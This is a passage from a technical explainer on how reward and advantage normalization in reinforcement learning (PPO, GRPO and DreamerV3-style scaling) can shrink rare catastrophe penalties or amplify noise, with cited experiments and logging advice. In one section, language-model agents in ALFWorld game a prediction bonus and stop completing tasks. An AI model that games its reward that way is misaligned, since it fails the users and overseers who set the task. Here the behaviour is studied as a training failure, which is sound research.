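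Standardizing rewards within an episode makes the 24 hourly rewards add up to zero, so a day without failures and a disastrous day have the same undiscounted total. The agent can learn only from differences between hours of the same day. Suppose all hours cost the same, except that an outage adds the same large amount to each of the last m hours. The standardized penalties then add up to √(m(24 − m)), which is 4.8 for a one-hour outage, 12 for twelve hours and zero for an outage that lasts all day.

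The trained agents nevertheless did well when Raut and colleagues evaluated them on actual costs. They compared the agents with fixed plans from an optimizer that assumes the risk of failure rises linearly with power flow, but in the simulator the risk jumps once the flow passes a threshold.

| Network and threshold (share of line capacity) | Cost, PPO | Cost, fixed plan | Failures per day, PPO | Failures per day, fixed plan |
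|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 buses, 0.4 | $1,696 | $1,912 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 54 buses, 0.5 | $1,710 | $1,896 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 54 buses, 0.6 | $1,703 | $1,842 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 138 buses, 0.1, extreme fire conditions | $327,615 | $396,996 | 0.20 | 1.14 |

On the larger network, the agent cut off four loads so that almost no power flowed through the fire zone. Standardization may have encouraged this caution, because subtracting the mean removes most of the cost of shedding load all day but leaves a large penalty for a line failure halfway through the day. On the smaller network with a threshold of 0.6, PPO had lower average costs than the fixed plan but more failures, and its costs varied about ten times as much from day to day. An underweighted penalty could produce that pattern, but so could a sensible decision to save on switching.

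The experiments can't distinguish these explanations, because they include no run without standardization and no run with a different failure cost. Raut and colleagues credit the method with more stable training, and they used the same learning rate and clipping range on both networks despite very different costs. This supports the claim that standardization makes settings easier to transfer, but it doesn't test whether the agents gave failures the right weight.

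### Trucks, legged robots and a robot arm

Penalties as extreme as the one in the running example occur in practice. *Variational Autoencoders for exteroceptive perception in reinforcement learning-based collision avoidance* (2024) penalizes a collision by 1,000, while the reward for any other step lies roughly between −1 and 1.

In *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2024) used realistic costs to train a simulated truck on a highway. A collision, a near collision or leaving the road cost 1,000 euros, and arriving earned 2.78 euros. They trained PPO with Stable-Baselines3's default settings, which normalize advantages within each minibatch of 64.

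| Weight on the arrival reward | Trips completed | Trips ending in a collision or off the road | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 1.56 m/s |
| 36 | 98.8% | 0.8% | 18.24 m/s |

With the realistic reward, the truck crawled along until time ran out, which doesn't seem to have been a sensible response to the high cost of accidents. The slow truck loses about 37 euros per trip under the original reward and the fast one about 9, counting only operating costs, arrivals and the accidents that ended trips. Near collisions could change this comparison, but Pathare and colleagues don't report how often they occurred. The ordinary reward was apparently drowned out, but normalization was never switched off, so the experiment doesn't show whether it contributed.

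Work on legged robots uses much larger windows. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) reports PPO settings for two humanoids in which a fall has a weight of −200 and following the commanded speed and direction has weights of 1 to 2. Each rollout collects 24 steps from each of 8,192 simulated robots, or 196,608 steps in total. Per-minibatch normalization is off, so the RSL-RL library normalizes over the whole rollout. At one fall per 10,000 steps, each window would contain about 20 falls. If ordinary advantages had a standard deviation of 1 before normalization, even a single fall in the window would keep an effective penalty of about 180. The first problem to look for is therefore an ordinary signal weakened relative to the entropy bonus, which has a weight of 0.008 or 0.01 for these robots. Sabatini and colleagues did not vary the penalty.

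Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, did vary the collision penalty, again with PPO and mostly default Stable-Baselines3 settings. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target without touching two pillars that it couldn't observe. Raising the penalty 25-fold barely changed the average distance from the pillars, which went from 9.6 to 9.9 millimeters. Raising it 50-fold increased the distance to 17.3 millimeters, but the effect was uneven across training runs.

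The reward in this comparison was the same at every distance outside a pillar, so a policy that just avoids contact has little reason to keep further away. That would explain these results more simply than a penalty that has stopped having any effect. Collisions were also common early in training, and Hao never turned normalization off. To separate the two effects, a study would have to vary the size of the penalty with normalization both on and off, and none of these applied studies did.

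### What to log during training

An engineer can detect most of these problems from a few quantities that the training code already computes.

Plotting σ over time alongside the number of catastrophes in each window shows which problem is occurring. If σ is usually low and jumps whenever a catastrophe occurs, the penalty is losing weight. If σ stays well above the standard deviation of the catastrophe-free samples, the ordinary signal is shrinking. With running reward scaling, if σ is still falling slowly long after catastrophes have stopped, old ones still dominate the average.

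The largest normalized value in each window, ignoring sign, shows whether the penalty has reached the limit set by normalization. In Stable-Baselines3, that limit is 7.875 for a minibatch of 64. If catastrophes regularly have normalized values of 7.8 or more in absolute terms, the specified size of the penalty no longer matters.

If the code clips rewards, the log should show the share of penalties that were clipped next to the raw rewards. The share of all rewards that were clipped is not enough, because catastrophes are so rare that the code could clip every one of them while clipping only one reward in 10,000.

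*EasyPPO* tracks the critic's explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that the critic predicts. When a penalty is rare, unpredictable catastrophes can account for nearly all of that variation, so the overall figure may stay near zero even when the critic predicts ordinary returns well. It therefore helps to compute explained variance separately for episodes without catastrophes.

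The most direct test is to double C and see whether the agent behaves differently. But an unchanged policy is ambiguous, because doubling a penalty that is already large enough to prevent catastrophes also has no further effect. To tell which is the case, the engineer can double the penalty in the raw rewards of stored rollouts that contain catastrophes, then recompute the normalized advantages with the same critic. If the effective penalty, averaged over both quiet and catastrophic windows, roughly doubles, the penalty has its intended weight. If it hardly changes, normalization or clipping is limiting it.

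## Does group normalization in language-model training behave the same way?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, and one of their most common methods, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), normalizes over much smaller windows than PPO does. GRPO has no critic. The model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16, and a checking program or a second model scores each one. An answer with score r gets the advantage

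(r − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores),

and this number applies to every token of the answer. The rest of the update resembles PPO's, including the clipped ratio.

### One catastrophe among eight answers

The bound on a single outlier in a batch also applies here, with the group size G in place of N. A catastrophic answer's advantage approaches −√(G − 1), and each of the others gets about +1/√(G − 1). Code that divides by G − 1 when computing the variance gives slightly smaller magnitudes. With eight answers, the catastrophic answer's limit is −2.47 instead of −2.65.

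Ordinary answers also get sizeable advantages in such small groups, because one of them is always the worst. The last column of the table gives the worst answer's average advantage when no catastrophe occurs, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Answers per group | Catastrophic answer | Each other answer | Worst answer in an ordinary group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 | −1.73 | +0.58 | −1.29 |
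| 8 | −2.65 | +0.38 | −1.58 |
| 16 | −3.87 | +0.26 | −1.85 |
| 64 | −7.94 | +0.13 | −2.37 |

With eight answers, a catastrophe counts only about 1.7 times as much as the worst answer in a typical group. With two, it counts no more than any other lower-scoring answer because, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, normalizing a pair keeps only the sign of the difference between the scores.

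The shortcut from the previous section, which gains 0.05 and causes a catastrophe once in 1,000 uses, becomes unattractive only when the effective penalty exceeds 50. GRPO would need more than 2,500 answers to each prompt to produce a penalty that large. Adding more prompts to the batch doesn't help, because GRPO normalizes each prompt's answers separately.

Group normalization weakens the ordinary signal much less. If 1 answer in 10,000 is catastrophic, only about 1 in 1,250 groups of eight contains a catastrophe. The differences between the other seven answers in that group almost disappear, but all the other groups keep theirs. The main danger in GRPO is therefore that the penalty loses its weight.

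### Measurements with outliers of known size

Li and colleagues, who proved these limits for GRPO, also measured how outliers affect real scores. Normalization obscures an outlier's size and spreads its effect across the whole group.

An obvious repair is to replace the mean with a robust center, such as a median, which one extreme score can hardly move. Li and colleagues prove that this isn't enough. If the divisor stays small, the outlier's advantage grows without limit. If the divisor grows enough to contain the outlier, the differences between the other answers vanish as before. Their method therefore also compresses each score's distance u from the robust center:

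compressed distance = u / √(1 + (u/κ)²).

Small distances hardly change, and no distance can exceed κ, which they set to 1. They call the result bounded credit.

The test shifted one score at a time, up or down, in 5,000 groups of 16 answers that a reward model had already scored. The largest shift was 16 times the standard deviation of all the scores, or about 113 times the typical standard deviation within a group, because scores within a group were much closer together.

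| Normalization | Growth of the divisor | Contrast kept between the other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.4-fold | 3.6% |
| Robust center only | 28.2-fold | 3.5% |
| Bounded credit | 1.9-fold | 52% |

At a quarter of that shift, standard normalization kept 14.5 percent of the contrast, and bounded credit kept 53 percent. The formula for a single outlier predicts the growth of the divisor under standard normalization almost exactly, at 27.4-fold for the larger shift and 6.9-fold for the smaller one, so it should also be reliable for larger penalties. A penalty of 1,000 group standard deviations would raise the divisor about 242-fold and leave 0.4 percent of the contrast.

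Li and colleagues also trained models with their full method, which changes both the advantages and how the algorithm combines the probability ratios of an answer's tokens. The baseline was GSPO, a variant of GRPO with one ratio per answer. In math training, the full method had a higher average over three runs than the baseline in all 20 combinations of model, reward type and benchmark. With a 4-billion-parameter model and reward-model scores, it gained 4.0 percentage points on average, but the change to the advantages alone gained only 1.0. Single runs on summarizing government reports also showed small gains. None of these runs had outliers inserted, so the gains don't measure protection against them.

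In this work the extreme score is corrupted data, so discarding its size helps, whereas a catastrophe penalty is extreme on purpose. Under the published formulas, the outlier in the strongest test would get an advantage of about −3.4 with bounded credit, compared with −3.75 under standard normalization. Bounded credit shrinks the penalty only slightly more than standard normalization does, and it preserves half of the ordinary contrast in the group, but it can't give the penalty its intended weight.

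### Pass/fail scores and the arcsine objective

In math and programming tasks, the score is often just 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let p be the probability that the model answers a certain prompt correctly. In a very large group the mean score is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Without the division, the update follows the gradient of p. With it, the update follows

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p).

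GRPO therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts instead of the average success rate. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) credits this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues and works out what happens in groups of finite size.

The factor 1/√(p(1 − p)) weights each prompt's success rate p, and it is 2 when the model succeeds half the time and about 4.6 at a success rate of 5 or 95 percent. Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") drops the division, so all prompts get the same weight and the objective is the plain success rate again. It also removes a separate normalization by answer length.

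Groups must be enormous for the arcsine objective to give rare failures the large weight that seems good for safety. With such groups, if a prompt leads to failure once in 10,000 tries, the weight is 100, or 50 times the weight at an even split. In groups of eight, nearly every group for such a prompt contains only passes, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Averaged over all groups of eight, the weight on the rare failure is only 2.65, compared with 1.86 at an even split.

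Groups that do contain a failure are also misleading, because they overstate how often the prompt fails. If a prompt that fails once in 10,000 tries fails in a group of eight, its failure rate in that group is at least one in eight. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that on extremely easy prompts, groups with mixed results overestimate the advantage of correct answers, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this bias.

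Raising the penalty doesn't help either. If every answer scores either 1 or −1,000, normalization produces the same advantages as it would for scores of 1 and 0. The size of the penalty cancels out for any group size.

Bay and Yearick estimated how much the division matters on 215,608 math problems for which another model's success rates were known. In very large groups, problems that this model solved less than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of the time would receive 24.7 percent of the total update with the division and 13.9 percent without it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0 and 14.3 percent. The division helped with difficult problems in that simulation. The hardest quarter reached a success rate of 0.99 with GRPO, which uses the division, and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO, which omits it. However, the simulated policies had one parameter per problem, and the analysis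 covers only pass/fail scores and leaves out ratio clipping.

### Overconfident forecasts

Forecasting is a good test of what happens when large penalties are less common than small rewards. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives an event probability q receives log q if it happens and log(1 − q) if it doesn't. Confident mistakes receive large penalties, and the best strategy is to report one's true belief.

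Suppose events of a certain kind happen 90 percent of the time and the model's forecasts scatter around 0.9. Raising a forecast by 0.01 gains about 0.011 when the event happens and loses about 0.1 when it doesn't. The loss is nine times as large but occurs a ninth as often, so the two cancel and the forecast stays at 0.9.

GRPO upsets this balance. All the answers in a group concern the same event, so they share an outcome. The standard deviation of their scores is nine times as large when the event doesn't happen as when it does, and GRPO divides by it. This makes the upward push in each of the 90 percent of groups where the event happens as strong as the downward push in each of the other 10 percent, so training moves the forecast towards certainty.

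*AlphaBet* (2026) found this kind of error in practice. It trained language-model forecasters with and without the division, using either the log score or the Brier score, which is based on squared error. With both scores, the division made the forecasts too extreme and their probabilities progressively worse, while accuracy in picking the most likely outcome stayed about the same. The Brier score is bounded and has the same ninefold difference in spread in the example above, so normalization can change what the model learns even when the penalty isn't enormous.

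*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* reports a similar shift with a bonus for varied answers. It predicts that the division would move the probabilities at which training settles by up to 0.19, and the probabilities in trained 9-billion-parameter models ended within 0.01 of the prediction.

### When the scores barely differ

Dividing by the standard deviation causes the opposite problem when all the scores in a group are close together. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, compare a group with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Normalization gives both groups the same advantages. If the small differences in the second group are mostly scoring noise, the model learns from that noise as strongly as it would from real differences. Weng and colleagues therefore subtract the group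 mean and multiply by a fixed factor of 6 instead of dividing by the standard deviation. In one diagnostic run, the model learned faster with this method than with standard normalization and reached a higher peak.

This also indirectly weakens the penalty for a catastrophe. An answer that scores a few hundredths of a point below the others in its group can get an advantage of −1.5, while a catastrophe in another group can get no lower than −2.65.

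The amount of noise that normalization passes into training depends on the kind of score. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division by the standard deviation improved both the quality and the variety of answers when a reward model gave finely graded, noisy scores. Removing it made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

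Pass/fail scores also limit the problem because the standard deviation in a group of eight with at least one pass and one failure is always between 0.33 and 0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) contrasts this with a recommendation task in which the score is the share of people who named the recommended item. If one of 40 people named it and the other lists in the group scored zero, normalization gives that one vote as much weight as 40 votes. One training run with such scores diverged after about 850 steps. Another run trained normally with a different model and a control on length, so the paper treats the 40-fold case as a worst case.

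### An experiment that isolated the division

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* gives the clearest demonstration of harm. It trained language-model agents on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. Agents earned 10 points for success and none for failure. They also received a bonus for correctly predicting what they would observe next, which looked harmless because it had a coefficient of 0.1 and could change an episode's total by at most 0.1.

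When every attempt in a group fails, however, the 10 points no longer distinguish the attempts and almost all the variation comes from the bonus. If the bonus is λs, where s is the prediction score, normalization gives

(λs − λ × mean of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s),

and λ cancels. The measured advantages in such groups reached 5 to 9 in magnitude, instead of about 0.1 without the division. They could exceed the limits in the table above because the code pooled all the steps of a group's four attempts, or up to 200 samples, for which the limit is about 14.

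The agents learned to be predictable instead of completing tasks. The table shows success rates for a 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over the last six validation checks.

| Prediction bonus | Normalization | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Mean and standard deviation | 1.0% |
| Yes | Mean only | 51.6% |
| Yes | Mean and standard deviation, groups with only failures left out | 39.6% |
| No | Mean and standard deviation | 49.5% |
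| No | Mean only | 52.6% |

The first two rows differ only in the division by the standard deviation, which shows that the collapse requires it. Reducing λ to 0.03 or 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse. Removing the division 70 steps after a collapse left the success rate at zero for the remaining 11 checks. Most versions ran with only one random seed, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain, but the gap between 1.0 and 51.6 percent is far larger than the noise.

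The same algebra applies to a huge penalty. If one reward causes most of the variation in a group, normalization gives it advantages of standard size whether its coefficient is 0.01 or 1,000, so the designer loses control over how much that reward counts.

### Other comparisons of normalization methods

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, compared normalization methods on math problems with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. On easy problems the models soon gave nearly uniform answers, so the standard deviation of the scores dropped and dividing by it enlarged the updates. Subtracting only the mean made training more stable and effective. On hard problems the scores stayed varied, and dividing by the standard deviation made little difference. As a compromise, they preferred to subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

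*Best Practice Critic Optimization* removed batch normalization from training with a critic. The gain was clearest on a set of 1,460 math problems that its 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve and should have learned almost perfectly. Training rewards stayed about the same, but results on a separate math competition improved. On a larger set of about 40,000 problems, the gain was modest, probably because training had not fully converged.

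*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, found no significant difference between normalizing within each group, normalizing within each minibatch and not normalizing. Test results and the growth in answer length were similar for all three, and Mistral chose minibatch normalization.

The reward in that work probably explains much of this. A correct answer earned 1 point, and bonuses and penalties for language and length changed the total by only 0.1. Mistral also removed problems that were too easy or too hard, and left out groups in which all advantages were zero. For pass/fail scores in groups of 16, the largest possible standard deviation is only about twice the smallest nonzero one. Dividing by the standard deviation is therefore similar to dividing by a constant, and Adam mostly cancels the effect of a constant.

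### From bounded scores to extreme penalties

A penalty of 1,000 removes the conditions that made normalization harmless for Mistral. In a group of eight pass/fail answers, one such penalty raises the standard deviation, which is the divisor, to about 330, at least 660 times its value in any ordinary group. A comparison in which the divisor varied about twofold is very weak evidence about this case.

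The findings about closely spaced scores carry over better because they concern groups without a catastrophe, and nearly all groups have none. They are a reason to stop dividing by the standard deviation, and doing so would also restore the penalty. With Dr. GRPO and a group of eight, the catastrophic answer gets an advantage of −875 and each of the others gets +125. Including each answer's own score in the group mean shrinks every advantage by the same eighth, so the effective penalty is still 1,000.

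But then nothing in the advantage limits the size of the update. Suppose a batch contains 128 groups of eight, as in Liu and colleagues' setup, and ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the gradients of different answers are similar in length and point in unrelated directions, one catastrophe makes the batch's gradient about 30 times as long as usual. Capping the gradient at its usual length would cut the penalty to about 30 and shrink everything else in the batch by the same factor. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as Liu and colleagues recommend, has almost the same effect. An effective penalty of 30 is more than ten times the maximum under GRPO with groups of eight, but still too small to discourage the shortcut.

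## Can a different scale estimate avoid both failures?

Most of the divisors so far have been standard deviations, which react strongly to a single extreme value. Other measures of spread react less, and some prevent one of the two failures, but no single divisor can provide everything a designer wants from normalization.

### The limit on any single scale factor

Let the penalty be K times the standard deviation of the ordinary signal, and let B be the largest normalized value that training can tolerate. Keeping the penalty C/σ within B requires a σ of at least C/B. The same σ divides the ordinary signal, so its standard deviation after scaling is at most

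s × B/C = B/K.

For K = 1,000 and B = 10, this is 0.01.

A designer wants updates of limited size, an ordinary signal large enough to learn from, and the intended ratio between penalties and that signal. A single divisor cannot provide all three. The table shows the results for four divisors in the running example.

| Divisor | Ordinary signal after scaling | Penalty after scaling | What gives way |
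|---|---|---|---|
| A constant 1 | 1 | −1,000 | Limited updates |
| The long-run standard deviation, about 10 | 0.1 | −99.5 | Part of the ordinary signal and part of the limit |
| A tenth of the largest penalty, or 100 | 0.01 | −10 | The ordinary signal |
| The standard deviation of each minibatch of 64 | About 1 in almost every minibatch | −7.87 | The ratio |

### Percentile ranges

The best-known alternative to the standard deviation is the percentile range used in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on trajectories that the model generates (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*). DreamerV3 divides advantages by max(1, S), where S is a moving average, with a decay of 0.99, of the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles of the returns in a batch.

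Two simpler divisors are the full range of returns and their standard deviation. With the full range, a few outliers would shrink every other return. The standard deviation is close to zero when rewards are sparse, so dividing by it amplifies noise. The floor of 1 prevents this when dividing by the percentile range, because returns that vary little are divided by 1 and keep their size.

If ordinary returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, S is about 3.3. An ordinary advantage of 1 becomes 0.3 and a penalty of 1,000 becomes 304. The ratio between them is unchanged and the ordinary signal is easy to see, but nothing limits the size of the update. Raising C to 10,000 would raise the scaled penalty to about 3,040.

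The 5th percentile fully reflects an event only when the event affects more than 5 percent of the returns, but one catastrophe can affect many returns. DreamerV3 computes returns over only 16 steps before relying on the critic. If the critic doesn't predict them, catastrophes that occur once in 10,000 steps enter less than 0.2 percent of the returns. With full returns from long episodes, about 5 percent of states would lie within the 513 steps before a catastrophe. At DreamerV3's γ of 0.997, the 5th percentile would then be about −210, and ordinary advantages would shrink more than 200-fold.

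The same thing can happen even with a short horizon early in training, when an agent fails often. If 6 percent of returns contain the full penalty, the batch's percentile range is about 1,000. If this lasts long enough for S to reach that value, then after the failures stop, S takes about 570 updates to fall below twice its normal value.

*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether DreamerV3's techniques also help PPO on 57 Atari games, with and without reward clipping, and on 35 simulated control tasks. With reward clipping, PPO did about equally well with and without the full set of techniques. Without clipping, the techniques recovered most of the performance that clipping provides. On the control tasks, where returns already lie between 0 and 1,000, the techniques made PPO worse.

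Percentile scaling contributed little to the Atari result. On its own, it helped slightly without reward clipping and hurt slightly when rewards were clipped. Sullivan and colleagues had to slow the moving average because a fast one could make returns on the control tasks drift down to zero.

They found that percentile scaling worked best with PPO's usual advantage normalization, but that combination removes the main benefit of percentile scaling for a rare penalty. If the code divides a minibatch by S and then by its standard deviation, S cancels out. If it divides by S afterwards, the normalization has already shrunk the penalty. In a minibatch of 64, the effective penalty is about 8 in both cases.

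In the large PPO study by Adkins and colleagues, percentile scaling raised performance when they tuned the settings for each task, but the dependence on tuning grew more than performance did. This was true with and without the floor, although the version with the floor did better when they tuned only a few settings per task.

Van Hasselt and colleagues had already described a percentile version of PopArt in an appendix. It chooses μ and σ so that a fixed share of targets, such as 99 percent, falls between −1 and 1. They warn against setting the share to 100 percent, because the scale is then sensitive to outliers and many updates may become very small. In the running example, with a share of 100 percent, a single penalty of 1,000 would raise σ to about 500 and shrink the ordinary signal's standard deviation to 0.002. With a share of 99 percent, σ would stay near 2.6 and the normalized penalty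 would be about −390.

The online version stores a lower and an upper threshold and adjusts both after every target. The size of each adjustment depends only on whether the target lies beyond the threshold, so a target of −1,000 moves the lower threshold no further than a target just below that threshold.

The appendix also has a shortcut that averages the smallest and largest target of each minibatch. For uniformly distributed targets, this is equivalent to using percentiles, but a rare penalty breaks the equivalence. With minibatches of 64 in the running example, it raises the average σ from about 2.3 to about 5.5.

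### The median absolute deviation

The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the samples from their own median. For normally distributed data it is about 0.67 standard deviations, so engineers usually multiply it by 1.48 to match the standard deviation. The size of extreme values doesn't affect it as long as they make up a small share of the data. A catastrophe rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore leaves it almost unchanged, and the penalty again enters the update at full size.

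The median absolute deviation works poorly when rewards are sparse. If a robot receives a reward only at its goal and 97 percent of its rewards are zero, the median absolute deviation is zero. Code that adds 0.00000001 to the divisor would then turn a reward of 1 into 100 million. The percentile range is also zero here, which is another reason for DreamerV3's floor on the divisor.

Applying the median absolute deviation to advantages avoids exact ties, because the critic's predictions are never perfect. But in an uneventful task, the divisor mostly measures the critic's errors. If those errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, an advantage of 0.6 for reaching the goal becomes 60 and a penalty of 1,000 becomes 100,000.

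### Floors and moving averages

A floor on σ has helped in at least one demanding task. In *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget*, Wijmans, Essa and Batra (2020) trained PPO agents to navigate to a given point in unfamiliar simulated houses. They scored the agents from 0 to 100, with higher scores for reaching the goal by a shorter path.

With a small image-processing network and minibatches of 384 steps, per-minibatch advantage normalization nearly prevented learning. Wijmans and colleagues suspected that because advantages can be tiny early in training, dividing by their standard deviation σ could produce spikes in the gradient. They also suspected that later in training, statistics from a single minibatch might be too noisy. They therefore kept σ from falling below 1 and replaced the minibatch statistics with moving averages. The table gives average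 scores over five runs for agents that saw color images but no depth.

| Advantage normalization | Small network, one day on one GPU | Small network, 75 million steps | Deeper network, one day on one GPU | Deeper network, 75 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per minibatch | 0.0 | 11.2 | 49.8 | 68.0 |
| Moving averages, σ at least 1 | 40.1 | 61.8 | 52.6 | 66.4 |
| None | 32.8 | 63.2 | 51.5 | 68.4 |

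The change rescued the small network and made no significant difference to the deeper one. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that a small σ probably explains the early harm, though they made both changes at once. Training still became unstable later, so neither cause explains the whole problem. They recommend leaving out advantage normalization altogether.

The floor keeps σ from getting too small. A catastrophe makes σ too large, so the matching protection would be a ceiling. Limiting σ to 3, for example, would keep the ordinary signal at a third of its size or more, but the penalty would be 333 after normalization.

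The moving average matters more here. Suppose σ starts at 1 and each minibatch of 64 has a weight of 1 percent in the average. A first catastrophe raises σ to about 12.5, so the normalized penalty is about −80, ten times as large as with per-minibatch statistics. Ordinary advantages then stay small for several hundred minibatches. A larger normalization window also increases the normalized penalty and shrinks ordinary advantages. In the limit, it restores the full ratio between the penalty and ordinary advantages but shrinks the ordinary signal to a tenth.

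### Return-based scaling and bounds on σ

Schaul and colleagues divide the critic's one-step errors, not its targets, so the critic predicts values in their original units. Their scale, which uses all the data since training began, is

σ² = variance of the rewards + (variance of γ) × (average squared return).

The discount γ has a variance because it is zero on the last step of an episode. In the running example, the first term of σ² is about 101. If only catastrophes end episodes, the second term adds about 0.5, so σ is close to the usual 10.

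For a standard Atari agent with one objective, the method made no meaningful difference to overall performance, probably because the agent's designers had already tuned it to cope with different scales. The method helped considerably when one network learned ten sets of values, with different discounts and clipped or unclipped rewards.

The full divisor is the largest of three numbers: σ itself, σ computed from the current batch alone, and the typical size of the untrained critic's predictions (about 0.01). The batch value prevents a huge update when a record-sized reward arrives. Schaul and colleagues note that it usually has no effect, because short stretches of data tend to underestimate the scale.

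A rare catastrophe is an exception. In the running example, the batch statistic exceeds the all-time σ whenever a batch of fewer than 10,000 samples contains a catastrophe. For a batch of 64, the statistic is about 125, so the critic divides that catastrophe's error by 125 and most ordinary errors by 10. As a result, it learns an average penalty of at most 0.008 per step instead of the true 0.1.

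The critic's design can also set a bound. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) use a critic that can represent only returns within a fixed range. They divide each reward by the larger of two numbers: the standard deviation of the running discounted return, and the highest return so far divided by the top of the range.

The formula as printed tracks the highest return, not the one largest in magnitude, so a penalty cannot raise the second number. With a range of −10 to 10 and a standard deviation of 10, a return of −1,000 becomes −100, which the critic can represent only as −10. If the formula tracked magnitudes, the divisor would rise to 100 and the ordinary signal would shrink to 0.01, which is the limit given at the start of this section.

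*Momba* (2026) uses the same approach for tasks with several kinds of reward but leaves out the standard deviation, which brought no benefit in its experiments. Without the standard deviation, a penalty would not affect the divisor in the printed formula.

### Frozen statistics and statistics without catastrophes

An engineer can also measure σ during an early phase and then freeze it. Every later batch is then divided by the same σ, which preserves the ratio. The result of Hsu and colleagues suggests that a constant often works as well as a running estimate. But the constant has to come from representative data. If the agent has a catastrophe every 1,000 steps during the measurement, σ freezes at about 32, and ordinary rewards stay too small for the rest of training. A frozen σ also doesn't adjust when the ordinary signal changes.

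A more targeted option is to leave catastrophes out of the statistics but still apply the resulting σ to every sample. The code can usually identify catastrophes because the environment issues the penalty. With catastrophes excluded, σ stays at 1 in the running example, however often they occur.

Excluding the penalty from the estimate of σ is simple for rewards but harder for advantages, because GAE spreads the penalty over dozens of earlier actions. The code could compute the advantages a second time without the penalty and calculate σ from those. This works if the critic did not predict the penalty. If the critic correctly predicted −826 for a robot on ice, removing the penalty creates a positive outlier of several hundred.

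Excluding catastrophes from the scale estimate leaves the penalty at 1,000 in the policy update, but a cap on the gradient's length can shrink it again, as in the GRPO example. Under the same assumptions about gradients, a cap at the usual length brings the effective penalty in a minibatch of 64 back to 8, and a cap at ten times that length brings it to 80. An engineer who changes the scale estimate therefore has to check the gradient cap too.

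### Logarithmic squashing

The methods so far multiply or divide. A nonlinear function can shrink large values more than small ones. DreamerV3 uses

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1),

which hardly changes values near zero. It turns 1 into 0.7 and 1,000 into 6.9, so both are a convenient size, but the ratio between them falls from 1,000 to 10.

Squashing the rewards themselves changes the agent's objective. For the shortcut from the first section, the expected penalty falls from 0.1 to 0.0007 per step and the gain hardly changes, so the agent should take the shortcut under the new objective.

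Many systems squash only the critic's targets and convert its predictions back with the inverse function. In principle, this loses nothing when the outcome is predictable. If a state always leads to −1,000, the critic learns −6.9 and the inverse gives −1,000. But small differences between large values become hard to learn. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a return rising from 19 to 20, which changes its plain logarithm by only 0.05.

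Random outcomes are a more serious problem. Suppose a state leads to −1,000 with 1 percent probability and to 0 otherwise. Its true value is −10. A critic trained on squared error learns the average of the squashed targets, 0.01 × (−6.9) = −0.069. Converting this back gives about −0.07, so the critic underestimates the expected penalty by a factor of about 140.

Pohlen and colleagues acknowledge that in environments with chance outcomes, training with squashed targets may not settle on the squashed version of the true best values. This is because averaging values and then applying a curved function generally gives a different result from applying the function first (Jensen's inequality). Their convergence proof for such environments also requires a smaller γ than they use in practice.

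One remedy is to do most of the averaging before the logarithm. In the method of van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, the critic's current prediction v first moves a small step towards the new target in original units:

intermediate target = v + β × (target − v).

The method then squashes this intermediate target and updates the critic towards it. With β = 0.001 and a prediction of 0, a target of −1,000 becomes −1 before squashing, and the logarithm compresses −1 much less than −1,000. When the same idea is applied to symlog in the 1 percent example, the prediction settles near −9.6. A smaller β brings it closer to −10 but slows learning.

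Sullivan and colleagues found that squashing the critic's targets helped PPO far more than any other technique they tested on Atari without reward clipping. It lowered performance in experiments by Adkins and colleagues, who note that their five tasks may not have varied enough in reward size to show a benefit. Neither study measured whether critics underestimated rare losses.

### How a categorical critic avoids the bias

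DreamerV3 avoids this bias by having its critic predict probabilities instead of a single squashed number. The critic assigns a probability to each of a set of fixed values, called bins, which are close together near zero and exponentially further apart towards the extremes. Its prediction is the probability-weighted average of the bins in original units.

For training, the code converts each target into weights on the two nearest bins, chosen so that their weighted average equals the target. The critic's cross-entropy loss is smallest when its probabilities match the average of these weights across targets. In the 1 percent example, the critic learns a probability of 0.99 for the bin at 0 and a total of 0.01 for the two bins around −1,000, which gives the correct average of −10.

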